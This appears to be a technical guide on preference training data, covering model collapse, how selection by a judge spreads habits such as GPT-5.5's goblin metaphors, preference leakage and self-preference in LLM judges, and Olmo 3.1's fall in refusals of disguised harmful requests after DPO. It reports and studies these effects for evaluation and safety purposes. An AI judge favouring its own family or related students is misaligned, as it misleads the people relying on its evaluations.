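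In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on the previous generation's output. Later generations became worse at predicting real text and produced some sequences that the first model would never have written. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations, so the search method may have caused some of the narrowing in the outputs.

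When a habit is already fairly common, selection changes its frequency much more than chance does. With 200,000 samples per round, random variation would typically move a 1% habit by about 0.07 percentage points over ten rounds. A judge that prefers the habit 60% of the time would add 4.9 points over the same period.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They analysed a chain of linear regressions, in which each model learns from noisy outputs of earlier ones. If *c* is the expected error of the first model, the error after *n* rounds is

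$$c\,n \ \text{ if new data replaces old,} \qquad c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le 1.65\,c \ \text{ if all data accumulates}$$

After ten rounds, the squared error is 10 times the original if each round's data replaces the previous data, and 1.55 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, round *i* contributes only 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise adds 1/*i*² of the original squared error.

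Their experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Each model trained from scratch, the first ones on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and later ones on stories by their predecessors. The models got worse at predicting the original stories when the new stories replaced the earlier data, but not when they were added to it. Giving later models more synthetic data, but none of the original, only slowed the decline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so keeping a fixed reference set protected the models even though that set was itself synthetic.

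Accumulation doesn't prevent every loss. In a test with images of faces, diversity still fell, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which models trained on accumulated data ended up worse than a model trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted despite mixing, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays below a fixed limit, but their own limit allows an error nearly two-thirds larger than the first model's.

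They kept every sample, good or bad, which is a more important gap for preference data. They left human filtering of the outputs, as in preference training, for future work.

### Retraining with selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, filled this gap. In their model of the loop, a judge sees *K* samples and picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r, where *r* is its score. This extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. The next model trains only on the winners. If r* is the highest score that the original model can reach, then in each round

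$$\text{average of } e^{r} \text{ rises by at least } \ \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of } e^{r}}{e^{r^*}}$$

The average therefore keeps rising as long as outputs differ in score. The increase of 0.2p(1 − p) in the earlier example has the same form, because p(1 − p) is the variance of a habit that is either present or absent. Eventually, only the outputs with the highest score remain. They keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the process preserves diversity that doesn't affect the score.

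The proof assumes a single reward that never changes, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that fits the winning outputs perfectly. Real models don't fully meet these assumptions, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of change than to the exact outcome.

It also links the number of rounds to β, the setting that holds a student close to its reference model. For large *K*, each round multiplies the probability of every output by e^r and then rescales. After *t* rounds the factor is e^(tr), the same as for one ideal run of preference training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking winners can therefore change a model as much as one ideal run at the common setting of β = 0.1.

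The same arithmetic applies to repeated DPO. If each round uses the previous student as its reference, two ideal rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.05, and the limit on drift weakens with each round. If every round uses the original model as its reference and the judge's preferences stay the same, the ideal result doesn't change between rounds. Keeping the original model as the reference can therefore limit the build-up of drift.

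Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset with equal numbers of images in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model came to generate mostly aeroplanes. The classes also became uneven when the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all. That reward didn't target any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The Nerdy reward seems to have been a similar case, since OpenAI intended it to encourage playfulness, not goblins.

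Judges can also change between rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a setting in which users' tastes shift a little each round towards the model's outputs. If training uses only outputs that users selected, any kind of output can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' tastes. A team could create the same effect by retraining its judge each round on the student's latest outputs.

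### Selecting by several preferences

If a single reward narrows the outputs, using several may keep them varied. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, May 2026) proves that this can work without any real data. Each selection uses one reward with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. Under certain conditions, the model ends up dividing its outputs between those that score highest on the first reward and those that score highest on the second, with the first group making up a share *a* near *q*.

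How near depends on what they call leakage. Let κ₁ limit how much the first reward boosts the second reward's favourites relative to its own, and let κ₂ do the same for the second reward. If the shares settle, then

$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

With *q* at 50% and both leakages at 0.1, the outputs that score highest under the first reward end up as between 44% and 56% of all outputs. With both leakages at 0.5, the bounds are 0% and 100%, so there is no guarantee.

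The conditions are demanding. The two groups of favourites must not overlap, and the original model must already produce some of each. All other outputs must become less likely in every round. The proof also assumes perfect training and a judge that chooses from many samples.

The experiments show what happens when the balance between preferences changes. Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with rewards that each favoured one class, and reported the entropy of the classes in the final images. Converting entropy to an effective number of classes gives these results:

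| Rewards used in selection | Effective number of classes (of 10) |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, used 30% and 70% of the time | 1.0 |
| Two, used 40% and 60% of the time | 2.2 |
| Two, used equally | 3.0 |
| Five, used equally | 5.4 |

A preference that governed 30% of the selections did nothing to prevent collapse. Even five equal preferences preserved only about half of the original variety. In another test with three learned reward models, variation in a score mostly survived only if that score was used in the selection.

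A test with a language model was closer to preference training. In each of 30 rounds, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote 500 responses to UltraFeedback prompts and was then trained on the winners with SFT. Selecting only for helpfulness made the responses less safe, and selecting only for safety made them less helpful. Alternating between the two kept both scores competitive. With alternation, the share of distinct two-word sequences was about 0.60, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for either reward alone. However, measures of distinct n-grams can miss a loss of ideas, as they did for Olmo 3.

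Using several judges doesn't help against a bias they share. If two judges both give the habit a 60% win rate, it grows as before. If one of them gives it 50% instead, the average win rate is 55%, and a 1% habit reaches 2.6% after ten rounds instead of 5.9%. The habit stops growing only if the second judge's win rate for it is as low as 40%. A team should therefore check that its judges disagree on the habits it is worried about.

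### Is collapse an outdated worry?

Lambert argues that model collapse is largely avoidable in practice. He writes that the failures mostly come from training a model on its own unfiltered and repetitive outputs, and that teams can prevent them by mixing in human data, using diverse teacher models, removing duplicates and applying strong quality filters. In *Lecture 7*, a talk based on his textbook, he calls collapse "an outdated worry" and cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues as part of the evidence.

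For collapse in Shumailov and colleagues' sense, he is probably right. Leading models have improved quickly while training on more and more synthetic data, and GPT-5.5 was a capable model that talked too much about goblins. But the goblin case shows that avoiding collapse doesn't prevent a habit from spreading, and Lambert's four safeguards offer uneven protection against that:

- Removing duplicates wouldn't have helped, because a thousand different answers can each mention a goblin once.
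- A quality filter would have made things worse if it had the same taste as the Nerdy reward. OpenAI itself notes that a single "little goblin" could be charming.
- Diverse teachers would have diluted the habit, as long as they didn't share it.
- Human data would also have diluted it, since people seldom use goblins as metaphors.

OpenAI hasn't published how much human data or how many teachers it used, so the case doesn't prove that these last two safeguards fail. The experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because they involved no selection.

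### How much fixed human data is enough

Fixed human data pulls each new model back towards its starting point. In the example with the 60% win rate, suppose that a share *h* of every round's training data comes from a fixed set in which the habit appears 1% of the time. The formula becomes

$$p' = 0.01\,h + (1-h)\,[\,p + 0.2\,p(1-p)\,]$$

| Fixed data in each round | Habit after 10 rounds | Habit in the long run |
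|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 46% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Selection multiplies the frequency of a rare habit by 1.2, so the habit stays rare only if model outputs make up less than 1/1.2, or 83%, of the data. The fixed share must therefore exceed about 17%, or 44% for a habit that wins 90% of comparisons. This agrees with *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), in which a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image generator from deliberately manipulated selection.

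The published guarantees require far more fixed data. Ferbach and colleagues prove a bound on a model's drift that applies only if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of samples the judge picks from (so less than an eighth for eight samples). The bound Wei and colleagues use for changing tastes suggests a limit below one-sixth on this share, even for weak preferences. These conditions are sufficient but probably not necessary. When selected outputs made up a third of the data in Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

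All these results concern models that imitate the winners. No one has measured what share of fixed pairs stabilises repeated DPO, so the table is only a rough guide for preference data. At Lambert's price of $1 to $10 per human preference, collecting human preferences for 40,000 pairs, a fifth of a 200,000-pair dataset, would cost $40,000 to $400,000. The team would pay this once, because it can reuse those pairs in every round. It should also check that responses with the habit don't win among those pairs as well.

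### Tracking words and traits between rounds

A team can find a growing habit much sooner in the preference pairs than in the model's outputs. With the 1% habit from the earlier example, a dataset of 200,000 pairs has about 3,960 in which only one response shows the habit. That response is chosen in about 2,376 of them and rejected in about 1,584. The difference of 792 is more than 12 standard errors, so the bias is obvious in the first round. The feature accuracy used earlier to find stylistic shortcuts would be only 50.2%, because it also counts the pairs in which the responses don't differ.

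A program can run this test for every word and short phrase in the dataset, so nobody has to suspect goblins beforehand. Rare words are harder to judge. If a word appears in one response in 1,000, the same 60% preference gives a difference of about 4 standard errors, and chance would produce about three differences that large among 50,000 words. People then need to read examples of the words at the top of the list, since some will be preferred for good reasons.

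If responses containing a word win more often but the word doesn't improve them, the team can remove some of the pairs in which they won. Removing 792 pairs, only 0.4% of the dataset, would equalize wins and losses for the 1% habit. The team should also find out why the judge picks responses with the word more often, or the next round will have the same problem.

The team should monitor the trained models as well, because training can spread a habit in ways that the pairs don't show:

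1. Keep a fixed set of prompts and sample every round's model on it with the same settings.
2. Compare each model with the one from before the first round, and not only with its predecessor. In the example, about 110 outputs from each model are enough to detect the difference after ten rounds, compared with 22,000 for one round.
3. Report each setting separately. If a personality accounts for 2.5% of responses, a tenfold rise there increases the overall rate by less than a quarter when rates start out equal. Also test the model without the system prompt, since the goblins spread beyond theirs.
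4. Measure known traits, such as giving up correct answers, and diversity of ideas. A word count can't detect traits that leave no trace in the text.

Using a word more often isn't always a fault. In their October review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context needs. They recommend comparing a model's text with other text written for a similar purpose and audience. Otherwise, a model would seem to overuse the word "goblin" just because its dataset had more fantasy stories. They also found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so a team will usually have to measure its own generators.

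A team that runs these checks before outputs enter the next dataset can still remove them easily. OpenAI found the cause too late for GPT-5.5.

### Recording which model wrote each sample

For every response, the dataset should record the model and its exact version, the date, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the training round. For every label, it should record the judge and its instructions. These records take little storage and are very hard to reconstruct later.

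A model's name isn't always enough to identify the version that produced a response. Wu and colleagues report that on September 25, 2026, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version that repeats itself less, but kept the same name in its programming interface. Only the date of a response shows which version produced it.

With these records, a team that discovers a bad reward can remove all the outputs of models trained on it. A word filter is less reliable because it deletes responses that mention frogs legitimately and keeps responses with the same forced whimsy about a creature that isn't on the list.

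Teams can also use records to find loops that nobody planned. A team that never trains on its own model's outputs may still use a public dataset whose responses came from a model related to its student, or from a generator trained on the same older dataset as the student. If most of the chosen responses trace back to one family of models, the fixed human data and the independent judges matter more.

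## Evaluating the trained model without a related judge

A team can correct its labels and remove every copied test question and still get a score that is too high, because the judge in the final evaluation can also be biased. Suppose GPT-4o writes the training responses, usually opening with a summary and ending with a bulleted list, and the student model learns to do the same. If GPT-4o then compares the student with another model, it may favor the student because of this format, even if people and other judges have no preference for it, an effect called preference leakage.

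### Measuring preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways in which a generator and a judge can be related:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developers fine-tuned the other model or trained on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and share much of their design and pretraining data.

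Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then used SFT to train a separate copy of each student model, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. Both students were base models, so they had not picked up habits from another chat model through instruction training. The three generators judged the resulting students against one another on Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions).

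Let W_ij be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student trained on model *i*'s answers, and let A_i be the average of W_ii and W_ij. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right]$$

These are the results for two Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
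| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each student's win rate from its own judge is 9.15 points above the two judges' average for that student. This is 19.9% of one student's average (45.95) and 16.9% of the other's (54.05), and the score is the mean of these percentages, 18.4%. When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 points here. If both judges are equally biased, each inflates its own student's win rate by about half that gap.

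| Models used as generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, but either could still overrate its own student, because the score only measures disagreement between the two judges. If both judges favor the same traits and both students learned those traits, the score is zero no matter how much the judges overrate them.

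### How the relation affects the score

For the other relations, Li and colleagues tested only Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair that showed the most leakage. The figures below are therefore probably higher than those for a typical pair of models.

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
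| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance test, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral student, which GPT-4o then judged. The Gemini version had the same design. Nearly all of the leakage remained despite the extra step. A team can therefore use a related judge without knowing it, if the model that generated a public dataset was trained on the judge's answers.

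The low figure for different series may not mean that the judges had little bias, because they were weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A judge that often guesses gives every student a win rate near 50%, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is biased.

Leakage also rose steadily with the share of related synthetic data in the training mix, and there was no safe threshold. It was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, and higher in writing and programming.

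### Why DPO showed less leakage than SFT

Leakage fell from 23.6% with SFT to 5.2% with DPO, which is the most relevant result for preference data. In the DPO test, Li and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on human-written instructions. They then took two responses to each prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini each label the pairs, and trained one student on each set of labels.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method, citing evidence that pairwise training memorises less than SFT. But the experiment also changed what the related model contributed. In the SFT test it wrote all the text the student learned to imitate, while in the DPO test it only chose the preferred responses. The difference may instead arise because labels carry less of a model's style than its text does.

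The 5.2% therefore applies to datasets like UltraFeedback, in which a judge labels other models' responses. It provides little evidence about strong-and-weak pairs, where one model writes every chosen response. Leakage could be higher if a judge from that model's family evaluates the student, but Li and colleagues did not test this case.

Even the 5.2% is uncertain, because small leakage scores can appear or vanish with the wording of a prompt. Rewording the judges' instructions on Arena-Hard raised the SFT score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the score for GPT-4o and Llama from −1.5% to 4.5%.

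### What the judge responds to

Judges don't seem to identify responses from student models trained on their own synthetic data. When Li and colleagues tested this, the judges' accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. Yet BERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, identified which of the three student models had produced a response 82.4% of the time, so the responses do contain traces of the models that generated the training data.

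Some of these traces are the same kinds of stylistic features that can reveal the label in training pairs. In another test, a separate model rewrote the students' responses before they were judged. Neutralising the style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the formatting cut it to 9.8%. About half of the leakage remained, and a team that rewrote responses this way would also be judging text that its model didn't write.

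### Preference for a model's own text and family

Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own responses. It differs from preference leakage, where the judge did not write the text it is judging. Self-preference matters when a student is its own judge, or when a judge's own responses serve as the baseline.

A judge may favor its own responses because they are better, not because they are its own. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts on its own responses with the majority verdict of three other models. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own responses a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen's responses only 50.0%. The three outside models gave Qwen's responses 54.5%, so Qwen's higher rating of its own work need not reflect self-preference. The outside models are an imperfect standard, since they agreed with people on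 only 74 of 100 comparisons.

Guessing can also look like self-preference. Chen and colleagues reported a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and only 2.1 points for the 14B version, and concluded that larger models are less biased. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reanalysed the same data. Where the judge's own response was worse, they replaced it with an equally inferior response from another model. The 0.5B model was guessing. It had given its own poor responses a 49.8% chance of winning, and it gave the replacements almost exactly the same chance. Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own responses by 22.9 points. Across four earlier sets of experiments, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

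*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored its own outputs 0.86 points higher than other models' outputs, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences.

A preference for the judge's own family is harder to dismiss. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare responses from all four, with no judge seeing its own responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen responses 62.0% support and the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the Qwen judge favored its own family by 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its average support for the other families (46.0%) gives a larger gap of 16 points, because Qwen's responses were also the best. The Yi judge also favored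 its own family by 7.6 points, but this second comparison made it look neutral because Yi's responses were the weakest.

All four families showed a surplus, from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't reduce it. The average surplus, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison.

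Familiarity may be part of the reason. The judges assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned text from other families, and accounting for this removed 61% of the family effect. A student trained on a judge's outputs would probably also write text to which the judge assigns high probability, which could explain leakage without any recognition by the judge. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

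### Can a team correct a biased judge?

Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4 was the judge, and one response in each pair came from a related student, such as Vicuna. They measured "error bias", which is how often the judge picks the related student's response when people preferred the other one, minus how often it makes the opposite mistake. If those rates are 30% and 12%, the error bias is 18 percentage points.

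| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Having the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing before judging | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Prompting the judge to be impartial did not help. Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias on similar held-out examples and subtracts it from new verdicts, worked best. Suppose the judge's log-odds for the related student are 0.5 too high on comparable writing questions. The correction then lowers a new 60% verdict in the student's favour from log-odds of 0.41 to −0.09, or 48%, so the other response wins.

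Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a bias of 7.3 points is still as large as many differences between models. Calibration also needs examples that resemble the new questions. Switching to an unrelated judge is simpler when one is available.

### Olmo 3.1's chat and safety scores

Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct shows why a rising chat score needs a second look. The table gives its results after each stage of training.

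| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, corrected for length) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety, average of six tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
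| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The conditions for preference leakage were present because Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label about half of the preference pairs, to write some of the responses in the pairs and in the SFT data, and to judge responses on AlpacaEval.

The evidence still doesn't show that leakage caused the 27.5-point rise. In experiments with a 7B model, strong-and-weak pairs from Qwen3, which GPT-4.1 had neither written nor labelled, raised the AlpacaEval score from 23.8 to 46.1. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised it to 47.0. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, about 1.2 points. Scores in mathematics and coding, which don't depend on a judge's preferences, also rose.

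Leakage could still have contributed. GPT-4.1's part in the SFT data may have inflated the scores before and after DPO, and the 7B comparison can't show that. GPT-4.1 might also favor the style of Qwen3 32B's responses for reasons other than being related. Ettinger and colleagues list "over-optimized style" among AlpacaEval's drawbacks. Having judges from other families compare the same saved responses would show how much of the rise depends on GPT-4.1.

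The average greatly understates the fall in safety. The model failed to refuse about 970 of WildJailbreak's 2,000 disguised harmful requests, up from about 330. It also answered more of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The average combines these two changes with the results of five other tests, one of which improved by 3.4 points, so it fell by only 3.2 points. For the 7B version, the safety average rose from 89.5 to 89.9 after DPO, even though refusals of the disguised harmful requests fell from 80.9% to 72.5%.

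The chosen responses are one possible cause. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of them, refuses only 25.7% of these harmful requests, far fewer than the student did before DPO. Testing this explanation would also require the refusal rate of Qwen3 0.6B, since DPO learns from the difference between the two models' responses. AlpacaEval did not detect the drop in refusals.

### An evaluation plan

The team should choose its tests, judges and minimum acceptable scores before training, so that it can't pick the most flattering judge afterwards.

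**Finding unrelated judges.** The team should list every model that wrote or labelled data at any stage, including SFT and reinforcement learning, and the models those models learned from. It should then choose judges from three model families that aren't on the list. If a developer keeps its training data secret, the team can only rule out judges whose relation to the listed models is public. Agreement with people isn't enough to justify choosing a judge, because, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out, overall accuracy can hide a judge's particular biases.

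The team should keep the responses fixed and change the judge. Each judge should compare the student's answers from before and after preference training on the same 1,000 new prompts, once in each order. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed. Random noise can't explain this, because a judge that picks a given response with probability *p* in either order, independently, reverses its verdict 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time, which is never more than 50%. Counting reversed verdicts as ties removes the advantage of position but also discards some real preferences, so the team should report how many verdicts reversed.

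The team should include one related judge as a check. This brings the total to four judges and 8,000 calls, 4% of the number needed to label 200,000 pairs. If the related judge gives the new model a 68% win rate and the others give it about 60%, the 8-point gap may be leakage, or the related judge may reward a trait that the others don't. A control student, trained on the same responses with an unrelated judge's labels, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the gap is just as large for that student, leakage from the labels isn't the explanation.

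**People can label a random subset of the comparisons.** With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points, and the labels cost roughly $400 to $4,000 at Lambert's prices. The annotators shouldn't know which model wrote which response, and the other precautions for auditing labels also apply. If the annotators prefer the new model 55% of the time and the judges prefer it 61% of the time on the same 400 comparisons, the team can subtract 6 points from the judges' result on all 1,000 prompts.

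Pham and colleagues used this correction for training labels. When the two models are close, the correction gives a more precise result than the human labels alone only if judges and people agree on more than about 75% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues' panel of three models was just below that level. If agreement is lower, the team should report the human result and use the judges mainly to find categories of prompts to examine more closely.

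**The evaluation should include tasks that need no judge.** Preference leakage can't affect scores on mathematics with known answers, code with hidden tests or instructions that a program can check, although test questions copied into the training data still can. A higher chat score with no change on these tasks doesn't prove leakage, because a model can become clearer or more polite without getting better at mathematics. In that case the human labels matter more, because they are the only other evidence that the chat improvement is real.

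**A safety evaluation should report three separate figures**, each with its own minimum: refusals of plainly harmful requests, refusals of disguised harmful requests, and answers to harmless requests that look harmful. If the only requirement had been an overall score of at least 88, Olmo 3.1 would have passed after DPO. A classifier usually decides what counts as a refusal, so people should read a sample of its decisions, including some responses it marked as safe. Evaluators should also test for known habits at this stage, such as abandoning correct answers.

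Judges can miss repetition across answers, so the team should measure diversity separately by counting distinct ideas and common openings, as described earlier, before and after preference training.
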